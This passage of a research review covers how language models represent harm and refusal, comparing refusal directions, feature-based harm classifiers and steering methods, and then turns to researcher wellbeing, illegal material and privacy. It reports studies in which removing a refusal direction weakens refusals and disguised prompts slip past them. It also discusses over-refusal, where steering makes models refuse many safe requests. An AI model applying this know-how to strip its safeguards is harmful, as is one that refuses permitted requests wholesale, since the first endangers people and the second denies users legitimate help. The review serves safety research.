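| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 points | 91% | 30% | 61 points |

On harmful requests alone, Llama looks slightly safer with the unusual characters than without them. But the harmless requests show that it had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. To find the cause, the team put the same template around ordinary text. The template accounted for the loss of this distinction on two of the four models, and the characters accounted for it on a third.

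These refusal rates don't show what happened inside the models. Llama may have failed to recognise harm in this format and refused because of the format, or it may have recognised which requests were harmful and refused them all anyway. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the loss with probes on the models' activations, but withdrew that result. Their experiment still shows why a study of refusal features needs harmless requests in the same format as the harmful ones. Without them, a feature that is active on the format could be mistaken for one that links harm to refusal.

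### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to influence refusal in every model they studied. This may seem odd if harm and refusal are separate and harms differ from one another. Much of the later work that appears to contradict their result measures something else.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt. Some call for a refusal on safety grounds, such as requests for help with a crime. Others have nothing to do with harm, such as questions that leave out necessary information or ask for something the model can't do. One kind is harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

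Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. With strong steering in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93% of those that didn't. Rates that high leave little room for the directions to differ, but the paper reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ. One direction led the model to stress that it isn't human, another produced short statements of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

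Many directions can therefore cause refusal, and one alone can still be enough. These results are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, who studied harmful requests, but they conflict with the broader claim that all refusal depends on one direction. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

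The paper's SAE features help explain the pattern. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were specific to particular styles or subjects. Different directions would then be mixtures of these features that mostly share the same core. Rebuilding each direction from its top refusal features gave average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

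This core resembles the shared set that Yeo and colleagues found, but the two papers appear to disagree about what shared features represent. Yeo and colleagues treat them as refusal features, while many of those in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* have labels about harmful requests or prohibited content. This is partly because the paper selected features by comparing prompts that the model rightly refused with harmless prompts that it answered, so on the safety prompts a feature for harm would be selected as easily as a feature for refusal. Several of these features also got harm labels on one dataset and labels about the model's abilities on another. A feature that is active both on a threat and on a request to look at a missing picture is unlikely to represent harm. Prompts that a model declines for harmless reasons are therefore a good test of whether a shared feature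 represents refusal, but Yeo and colleagues used only harmful categories.

The two papers conflict more seriously on how much refusal directions vary. Zhao and colleagues also computed directions for each category, using only harmful requests. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other categories, while the harm direction for the same category averaged only 0.6. They conclude that harm directions vary with the type of harm but refusal directions hardly do. However, the other paper's figures of 0.4 to 0.6 are for refusal directions.

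The wider range of prompts probably explains some of the difference, because the safety directions in that paper were closer to each other than to the rest. The models and datasets also differ. Computing the directions on both sets of prompts in one model would show how much disagreement remains.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether subtracting the harm directions of different categories made Qwen2 judge requests involving hate, harassment or violence to be harmless. Subtracting the direction from the same category or from adult content worked for all the requests, while the direction from political campaigning worked for 32%. This suggests that the model represents the harm in violent and sexual requests in a similar way. However, each figure is for the best layer, which inflates the results, and the test did not cover the reverse case of subtracting the violence direction on adult content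 requests.

A single refusal direction can also have many sources, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence of a single mechanism. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, traced one refusal direction in each of four transformers back to the attention and MLP steps that write it into the residual stream. Between 28% and 48% of the earlier steps reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening on the whole stream. Attention steps supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, while some MLP steps worked against it. Siu and colleagues make no claim about whether refusal has other directions, and their result is compatible with one or several.

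All of these studies used transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether the refusal direction also exists in other kinds of models, such as Falcon-Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They ran the same prompts through two models and looked for a rotation that aligned one model's activations with the other's. A rotation can't stretch or reshape the activations, so it has little freedom to create a false match.

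A harm probe from Llama 3.1, carried over by the rotation, separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba almost perfectly. On a difficult held-out category, it scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own probe, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33. The refusal direction also carried over, and removing it weakened Falcon-Mamba's refusals far more than removing a random direction did. The effect was smaller in RWKV-6, which has a different recurrent design.

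These results extend the single-direction account to new architectures, but they don't show whether the models share a representation of harm, of refusal, or of both. Bosco and Srinivasan compute their refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it mixes harm with refusal, as the original recipe does. They also report that the direction their harm detector uses identifies harmful prompts well, but that amplifying it doesn't control refusal. This fits the distinction between recognising harm and refusing, but a probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use.

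## Using harm features to detect requests and adjust refusals

A feature can be useful for detecting harmful requests even if it doesn't cause refusals. But training an SAE is expensive, so the feature has to offer something that a simpler tool doesn't. For detection, that tool is a linear probe on the model's raw activations. For making a model refuse more often, it is usually a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation.

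### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons prompts

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared a classifier trained on SAE features with one trained on raw activations, using harmful and harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They presented this work, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, as preliminary. They trained both classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and on one they call the "human" dataset.

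On the synthetic sets, the features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, if the team used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt instead of its activation on the last token. On the human dataset, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features had their clearest advantage on prompts the team had translated into other languages or encoded, where their ROC AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. ROC AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

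The features seem to have missed some useful information, even though the team had added extra biology text to the SAE's training data. Where classifiers trained on features did worse than those trained on raw activations, adding the SAE's error term closed the gap. A classifier trained on the error term alone did about as well as the others. The team didn't investigate this, but suggests that the sparsity penalty shrinks the features' strengths and leaves part of them in the error term.

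The features were more useful for showing what the classifier had learned. One that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to a kind of formatting instruction that was, by chance, more common in the harmless training prompts. When Bricken and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier judged almost all of them harmless. A similar search through raw activations had found only much weaker flaws. This is a good argument for using features to check a probe's training data, although Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, report similar results in finding such patterns with simple methods that don't need an SAE.

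### A comparison that measures refusal

Yeo and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for features. They compared a classifier that used only the shared refusal features with a dense probe, which uses every number in the activation. They trained both on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on new plain harmful requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered.

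| Model | Classifier | Plain harmful requests | Disguised requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Dense probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random baseline | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense probe | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random baseline | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

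The scoring appears to count "harmless" as the correct answer for disguised requests, so this result would not show that features catch disguised requests the probe misses. The paper says that a probe which had found the refusal signal should classify these requests as harmless, and it faults the dense probe for calling them harmful. The random baseline supports this reading. In Gemma it scored 0 on one group and 1.0 on the other, as would a classifier that called everything harmless if the correct answers were "harmful" for the first group and "harmless" for the second.

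On that reading, the dense probe in Llama flagged 97% of the disguised requests as harmful, and the refusal features flagged 34%. The probe may not be a good detector either, because the test included no harmless requests and a probe that flagged everything would do just as well. But the comparison suggests that refusal features track whether the model will refuse, which makes them a poor choice for catching requests that have got past the model's refusals.

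### Google DeepMind's negative result

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test better suited to detection. They labelled a request harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model answered. They chose this task partly because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses every number in the activation.

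The team used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, training its classifiers on 4,046 prompts and testing them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included kinds of disguise that weren't in the training data. They also included harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words, so a detector that responded only to alarming words would wrongly flag them.

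The dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new datasets. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the new datasets. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probes.

A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, with every feature available, was also significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Limiting the classifier to a few features therefore can't fully explain the gap, and some of the useful information must have been in the error term. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that it may do so but the SAE failed to learn it.

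The features did help the team clean the data. With them, the team quickly found that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team notes that removing these patterns probably helped the dense probes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs.

The three studies reached different conclusions largely because they tested different things. Anthropic's classifiers had to recognise one subject and could use every feature in a dictionary trained with extra biology text. Yeo and colleagues measured agreement with the model's refusals. Google DeepMind tested for harmful intent across many subjects and compared features against a probe that the team had worked to make strong. The strength of the baseline matters a great deal. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team behind *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*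 says that early gains for SAEs repeatedly misled it, then disappeared once it found a good baseline. A linear probe is therefore the better default for detecting harmful intent, and features can be used to find out what the probe has learned.

### Choosing a detection threshold

Any detector of this kind produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system acts. ROC AUC is little help in choosing this threshold because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all users.

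Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. If the detector flags a proportion $a$ of the harmful requests and $b$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{false alarms per true detection} = \frac{999{,}000\,b}{1{,}000\,a} = \frac{999\,b}{a}$$

The error rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | True detections | False alarms | False alarms per true detection |
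|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 52.6 |
| Medium | 85% | 1% | 850 | 9,990 | 11.8 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 1.7 |

At the low threshold, a service that refused every flagged request would turn away almost 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. Even at the high threshold, most of the requests it refused would be harmless, and it would let 400 harmful ones through.

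The low threshold makes more sense if a flag only triggers a second check that uses more compute, such as a larger model reading the whole conversation. If this check confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones, the two stages together would catch about 900 harmful requests with 999 false alarms. The high threshold alone would catch 600 with the same number of false alarms. The 2% may be too low, though, because the harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones that look most like harmful ones.

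### Steering a model towards refusal

Researchers can also use features to change a model's behaviour directly. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a feature that would make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which features were active while the model refused a single request about making a weapon, which gave fewer than 100 candidates. They then amplified candidates on 250 other questions and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

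For the main tests, they kept this feature at one of two raised values throughout every conversation. WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many worded to mislead a model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
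| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering clearly made the model more resistant to harmful requests, but the model also refused far more safe ones. The harm gap between unsafe and safe WildGuard prompts was 52 points without steering, 50 with moderate steering and 28 with strong steering. So steering made the model more reluctant in general but no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The system prompt left the gap at 51 points and protected better against multi-turn attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, it stopped fewer of the unsafe WildGuard prompts.

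Steering also lowered accuracy, even though the model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions that O'Brien and colleagues examined. It got them wrong, and on MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other. To test whether the refusal feature in particular caused this, the team amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy could fall even further, and in one reply the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from holding any one feature at a high value on every token.

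The SAE was small, with 24,576 features, and a larger one might have had a more precise feature. But an initial test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Steering raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80%, but it also raised refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%. The team suggests steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious.

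### REINS and its gate

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tried such a gate with a different kind of steering. They argue that strengthening refusal isn't enough when a model already has strong support for continuing with a harmful answer. Their method therefore suppresses the features that support the harmful answer to the current prompt, and strengthens a fixed set of features that are more active in refusals than in ordinary or harmful answers.

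They tested it on GUISE, their own set of 900 harmful requests placed inside plausible tasks, such as writing a screenplay. The set covers hate, crime, violence, pornography and self-harm, and pairs each request with a safe one on a similar theme. On Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the method reduced harmful replies from 90.3% to 26.3% and raised clear refusals from 3.7% to 63.7%. The starting figure is high partly because the team rewrote prompts that had failed to draw a harmful reply from this model.

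Suppressing the harmful features alone mostly produced harmless replies that weren't refusals, while strengthening the refusal features alone produced more refusals but left many harmful replies. Doing both worked best but still had the drawback that O'Brien and colleagues had found, which the gate removed.

| Measure | No steering | REINS | REINS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to harmful prompts | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
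| Refusals of matched safe prompts | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench score for open-ended answers | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

The gate is a detector built from SAE features. Ding and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a prompt, applied the same subtraction that gives the refusal direction, and kept the features with the largest differences. The gate opens when a new prompt's features are similar enough to this pattern. They set the similarity threshold so that the gate would open on as many harmful prompts as possible but on fewer than 10% of harmless ones in the calibration data. On the test data, it opened on 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones.

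A service that sent a stock refusal whenever the gate opened would have refused 99.3% of the harmful prompts, while the gated method, which steers the model instead, still gave harmful replies to more than a quarter. Steering could still be preferable if it led to more considerate or more specific replies, but the tests would need to measure that. The gate may also catch a smaller share of harmful prompts elsewhere, because its calibration prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, and Google DeepMind's feature classifiers lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the gate would raise about 35 false alarms for each harmful request it detected, even at the error rates measured in these tests.

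Ding and colleagues named one of their baselines after the method from O'Brien and colleagues, but it suppresses features that are more active on harmful prompts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature. The baseline's poor result of 65.0% harmful replies is therefore weak evidence about the original method. The main tests also used base models. On Gemma 3 1B, the one chat model that Ding and colleagues steered, harmful replies fell only from 82.0% to 51.7%, and refusals reached 21.3%.

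### Reducing toxic language

Some developers may want a model to stop using abusive language without refusing anything. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and Gemma 2 2B for features that responded to profanity, vulgarity and insults. They either ablated these features or steered the model away from them, then used an automatic classifier to rate the toxicity of the next 20 tokens the model wrote.

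Ablation had a moderate effect, smaller than fine-tuning the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. Strong steering reduced toxicity by up to 20% more than the competing methods. But it also made nearly all of GPT-2's text incoherent, so toxicity may have fallen partly because the text could no longer insult anyone. Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as before in most settings. The two models differ in both size and type of SAE, and the study can't show which of these explains the different results.

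Accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed in either model, even where GPT-2 could no longer write coherently. REINS without its gate showed a similar mismatch, losing about 5 points on MMLU-Pro but more than half its MT-Bench score. Phi-3 Mini showed the opposite pattern, with text that stayed coherent while accuracy fell sharply. Anyone who steers a model therefore needs to test both its knowledge and its writing.

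A larger dictionary made the steering less effective. With 65,000 features instead of 16,000, Gemma's toxicity scores were 0.062 higher on average, because the toxic features had split into narrower ones. Steering with the sum of those narrower features reduced the difference to 0.01.

Goyal and colleagues also steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B only on tokens that activated a toxic feature, and asked it about the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful. The model still answered much as it normally would, but it censored or altered some words. A teacher would probably want this, but it would be a problem for a lawyer who needs the exact words of a threat.

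### Who bears the cost of false alarms

False alarms will be concentrated among people with good reasons to ask about violence or sex. A nurse might ask how to record injuries after a sexual assault, a lawyer might want a summary of the evidence in an abuse case, and a survivor might ask whether what a partner did to her was a crime. The overall false-alarm rate can still look acceptable because most requests have nothing to do with these subjects.

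Suppose that 20,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests are of this kind, and that the detector wrongly flags 30% of them but only 0.4% of the rest. It would then raise about 6,000 false alarms on these requests and 4,000 on all the others. The overall rate is still 1%, as at the medium threshold, but 60% of the false alarms fall on 2% of the requests. If each question independently had a 30% chance of being flagged, a nurse who asked ten such questions would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm.

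A detector built on a feature for the topic of sexual violence would do even worse, since that feature should be active on nearly all of these questions. A detector of harmful intent should do better, but only tests on realistic questions from each group can show by how much. Services would also need to report false-alarm rates for each group separately, because at these rates even a detector that flagged all 20,000 requests would have an overall false-alarm rate of only about 2.4%.

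A false alarm would also affect each of them differently. The nurse can probably find the answer elsewhere, though perhaps not quickly enough for her patient. A refusal would delay the lawyer, but a steered model that leaves out the violent parts of the evidence could do more damage because the summary might look complete. The survivor may take a refusal as a judgement on her and not ask anyone else. A false alarm would harm her much less if it led the model to answer carefully and mention where she could get help.

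## Protecting researchers and the people in the data

Before a team can build a detector or test a refusal, someone usually has to read passages that activate the features. For harm features, some of these passages are unpleasant, and the usual methods produce more extreme passages than an ordinary sample of the same text would.

### How ranking and steering bring up disturbing text

Suppose 100 passages in a collection of 100,000 describe violence graphically. Someone who read 20 passages at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing a graphic one, but the 20 that most strongly activate a violence feature could all be graphic. Templeton and colleagues drew their published examples from the top 20 for each feature, and left the examples for the hatred and slur features out of their main paper because they were so offensive. Someone who read the top 20 for each of the 309 pornography features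 that Weng and colleagues found would read 6,180 passages.

Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, include this kind of reading among the risks of language research. One of their examples is naming the topics in a collection by reading its most representative documents, which is close to what a feature researcher does. They also warn that people are less prepared for harmful text when they aren't looking for it. Feature researchers can easily come across it unexpectedly, because they don't know what an unlabelled feature responds to until they look.

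Steering creates new text of this kind. When Templeton and colleagues set a hatred feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to 20 times its highest observed value, the model produced a mix of racist abuse and self-condemnation. They found this "unnerving", partly because of the abuse and partly because the self-criticism suggested some sort of internal conflict. The output doesn't show whether there was one, since a model trained to condemn racism may well condemn it in its own earlier sentences. The researchers found the text disturbing even though they knew what had caused it.

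Producing abuse may affect people differently from reading it. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue this in *When Testing AI Tests Us* about red-teamers, who play malicious users to draw harmful replies out of a model. They cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though less so when the learner communicated only by text. The analogy with steering is loose, because a researcher who changes a feature's value doesn't have to think or write like an abuser. But she still causes the abusive output, and there seem to be no studies of how that affects people.

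### What is known about harm to moderators

According to *AURA* (2024), there is limited evidence on people who do this kind of content work for AI safety. The closest well-studied group is content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. They found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% and low wellbeing in 28.8%. A third had scores associated with clinical depression. An earlier survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6%, but it recruited anonymously online, so moderators who were already struggling may have been more likely to answer. This is less of a problem in the 2025 survey because 80% of the moderators responded.

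Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The two less exposed groups scored almost the same, so this looks more like a step than the dose–response effect Spence and DeMarco call it. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from contact with other people's suffering, followed the same pattern.

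This is mildly reassuring for feature researchers, who more typically read harmful passages once a week than all day. However, a survey taken at a single time can't show that exposure caused the distress. The question was also about content the moderators *found* distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing.

### Measures that might reduce the harm

The most relevant experiment is *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), because it used text. In it, 80 people in four groups of 20 moderated 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. The first group saw the original comments. The second saw them with the target of the hatred hidden, the third with offensive phrases softened by a language model, and the fourth with both changes and the option to click to see the original. The emotional balance scale runs from −24 to +24, and higher scores are better.

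| Version of the comments | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Emotional balance before | Emotional balance after | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 12.00 | 1.95 | 0.79 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 10.65 | 2.70 | 0.75 | 18.1 |
| Phrases softened | 3.66 | 10.35 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on click | 3.58 | 10.35 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 25.2 |

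All three changes made the comments seem less hateful, but none significantly reduced the decline in mood or the rise in fatigue. Accuracy didn't differ significantly either. Softening the phrases made the task about 40% longer, so people spent more time with milder text, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. Three quarters of those who saw only softened phrases said the softening had protected them, so asking people whether a measure helps is a poor way to test it. With 20 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a single session can't show what happens over months.

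The evidence on blurring images is mixed. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, had online workers classify violent, sexual and safe images under six designs. A strong blur that the workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. When they could remove the blur, accuracy was about the same as with clear images, and the emotional impact was smaller. Each worker saw only nine images.

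In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurred images with working moderators at Google. Greyscale improved positive mood, while blurring lowered it and irritated the moderators. Neither changed negative mood. Larger simulations, with more than 300 people each, have since found that a fixed blur or greyscale had no benefit for anxiety, mood or intrusive memories, even when people could choose the format. A control that lets viewers decide how much to see is worth having, mainly because it takes little to add, but it doesn't justify showing people more material.

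Pleasant breaks don't seem to help moderators much. *Awe versus aww* had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented posts, and found that showing pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks had little effect. People who had moderated for longer had a worse experience.

The evidence for resilience training is weak. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators whose employer, TaskUs, offered them regular resilience sessions during paid time. Their average secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 21.1 in the first three months of employment to 21.2 after about a year, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout and resilience got slightly worse.

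The study had no comparison group, and its researchers work for TaskUs. Only 131 people had a final score. Those people averaged 20.2 at the start, so the other 180 must have averaged about 21.8. Some of those 180 had joined too late to be surveyed again, but if people under more stress were more likely to leave, the final average would look better than it should.

Employers' support also has to be private. At the company Spence and DeMarco surveyed, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in distress or wellbeing. Moderators who worried about confidentiality did worse on all three measures.

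### Precautions in working order

None of these measures is well enough supported to rely on, so the safest approach is to reduce what people read in the first place. For a study of harm features, a sensible order of work would be:

1. **Decide what anyone has to read.** Software can calculate precision, recall and delta frequency without showing a passage to anyone. Kirk and colleagues recommend building the code on dummy data and bringing in the real text only when it is needed. For the 309 pornography features, reading six passages for each of 30 chosen features would mean 180 passages instead of 6,180.
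2. **Screen automatically.** A classifier can remove most graphic passages before anyone sees them. The team should record how many it removed, because a feature that responds only to graphic text would otherwise seem to have hardly any examples.
3. **Read labels before passages.** Automated labels are too unreliable to decide what a feature represents, but they are good enough to warn a reader and to sort features by subject.
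4. **Hide the text by default.** The screen can show the label and the strength of the activation, and reveal a sentence at a time on request. Permanently masking offensive words won't work well, because the masked word is often the one that activated the feature.
5. **Brief people and let them opt out.** Annotators need to know the subject and the likely severity before they agree to start. They should be able to decline one subject, such as sexual violence, without giving a reason or losing pay.
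6. **Limit the sessions.** The survey results favour keeping this reading to one or two days a week, but nobody has established a safe number of passages. Sharing the work reduces each person's exposure, though it exposes more people.
7. **Check in, offer support and debrief.** Kirk and colleagues suggest both anonymous and individual ways to raise problems. A small laboratory that can't pay for counselling can at least refer people to a university service or free public resources.

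Random examples from the whole range of a feature's activations are usually less distressing to read than the 20 examples that activate it most, and they are a better guide to what the feature represents.

Researchers can often run steering experiments without generating text. To test whether a harm feature makes refusal more likely, they can measure the activation along the refusal direction before the model writes anything. When the replies themselves matter, a classifier can rate them first, and a person can check a small sample.

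Researchers also face risks after they finish reading the material. Kirk and colleagues describe how people responded to a paper on online misogyny by abusing its authors, publishing their personal details and complaining to their funders. They advise researchers to warn their employer before publishing, remove personal contact details from the web, and feel free to refuse interviews.

### Child sexual abuse material

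Kirk and colleagues say that child abuse material probably needs safeguards beyond their guidelines, mainly for legal reasons. Blurring an image may protect the viewer, but possessing the file can still be a crime.

US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing sexual abuse images of children and has no general exemption for research. It allows a defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. English law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possession, but courts treat it sceptically. That defence doesn't cover making an image, and downloading one can count as making it. Both countries also prohibit at least some computer-generated images, so a researcher who steered an image model to see what it could produce might commit an offence. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether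 models can generate such material, because developers who tried it risked breaking the law.

Most of these offences concern images, but text, which most SAE research uses, can also be illegal. Canadian and Australian law can cover written material, as can obscenity law in the United States. Because the rules differ between countries and keep changing, a team needs legal advice before it collects any data, including advice on where to store it and who will have access.

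A dataset collected from the web can contain illegal images without its users knowing. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of almost six billion image links and captions that developers had used to train image generators. Outside checks confirmed over 1,000 of them. Anyone who had downloaded the images from those links could have possessed illegal files. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

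The Stanford researchers avoided viewing the abuse by relying mainly on hash matching, which turns each image into a short code and compares it with a list of codes for known illegal images. This is a good approach for other teams, although it can't find images whose codes aren't yet on the list.

Ranking images by how strongly they activate a feature would be especially dangerous. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to relevant images even though the SAE was trained only on text. If a dictionary has a feature for child abuse, using it to rank an unscreened image collection could put illegal images at the top of the results and save copies of them. Any image collection therefore needs hash matching before a feature search, preferably by an organisation with legal authority to do it.

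If suspected material turns up anyway, the researcher should stop and not copy it or send it to colleagues for a second opinion. The employer's lawyer or a named safety officer can then report it to the right body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. The team has to decide who that person is before the project starts.

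Researchers can study how a model recognises child sexual abuse without using abuse material. Child-protection guidance, statutes, court reports that omit details, and short requests that the model refuses should activate a topic feature if the dictionary has one. These texts might not activate a feature that responds only to the abuse material itself, but researchers should accept that gap.

### People who never agreed to appear

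Web text contains court reports that name victims, posts by survivors, and accusations that may be false. The people in these texts didn't agree to take part in research, and most will never know they did. Ranking passages by how strongly they activate a feature can also make these people easier to find, because it may pick out a passage about an assault from billions of others and list it among 20 on the feature's page.

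Even for a feature about Los Angeles, a harmless subject, the examples that Templeton and colleagues published include phone numbers and an email address, presumably because the feature responds to local area codes. The examples for a sexual violence feature could similarly include a survivor's name and town. Large dictionaries also have features for individual famous people, so one might have a feature for the victim of a widely reported crime.

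Kirk and colleagues recommend removing identifying information. They also warn that researchers, especially those outside the group concerned, can begin to treat people's suffering as abstract data. For feature research, the simplest precaution is to replace names, places and contact details before anyone reads a passage, then measure the feature's activation again on the altered text. If the activation hardly changes, the details weren't needed, but a large change means the feature may respond to the person rather than the violence.

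Automated labelling should come after this step, because it often means sending passages to another company's model. Storing a reference to each document instead of a copy also helps, because if a survivor later has a post taken down, the project will no longer show it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to information about a person's health or sex life. It makes allowances for research, but only with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. The regulation still applies to court reports that have been made public. But it doesn't protect the dead, so it would do little for a murder victim, or for relatives whom the text doesn't identify.

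Ethics boards may not review some of the risks of this research. Under the main US rules for federally funded research, a human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with or about whom they use identifiable private information. Public web text often falls outside that definition, so a board may decide that a study of it needs no review. Under the same rules, boards should not consider the possible long-term effects of applying the results, which would include someone later misusing a steering method.

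Ethics boards usually don't count researchers and paid annotators as human subjects. The board at Park and colleagues' university reviewed their experiment because the moderators were participants in it. The team warned the moderators about the content and let them withdraw at any time. If the same people had been hired to label the same comments, a board might never have reviewed the plan. Savio and colleagues received an exemption from their company's board because they analysed existing survey data without names, so the exemption isn't evidence about whether the moderators' daily work was safe.

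A team that doesn't need a board's approval can still ask for its advice. It can also write a plan for protecting annotators and people named in the data, and for handling illegal material, then have someone outside the project review it. Kirk and colleagues treat annotators as members of the research team, which would give annotators a say in that plan before they read anything.

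## Showing and releasing harm features

A team that has tested a harm feature has to decide how much of the work to show. Passages can distress readers and expose the people they describe, while feature numbers, weights and steering tools can help someone change how a model behaves. A precaution against one harm often doesn't prevent the other, so the team should consider each item separately.

| What the team publishes | What a reader gains | What harm it can do |
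|---|---|---|
| Feature label | The subject in a few words | It can overstate what the feature represents, or repeat crude or coded terms |
| Paraphrase | The gist of an example without its wording | It hides the words that activated the feature, so readers have to trust the team |
| Masked passage | The context, and where in it the feature was active | It can still be disturbing, or identify someone |
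| Full passage | A chance to judge the label | It can distress readers, expose victims and occasionally give instructions |
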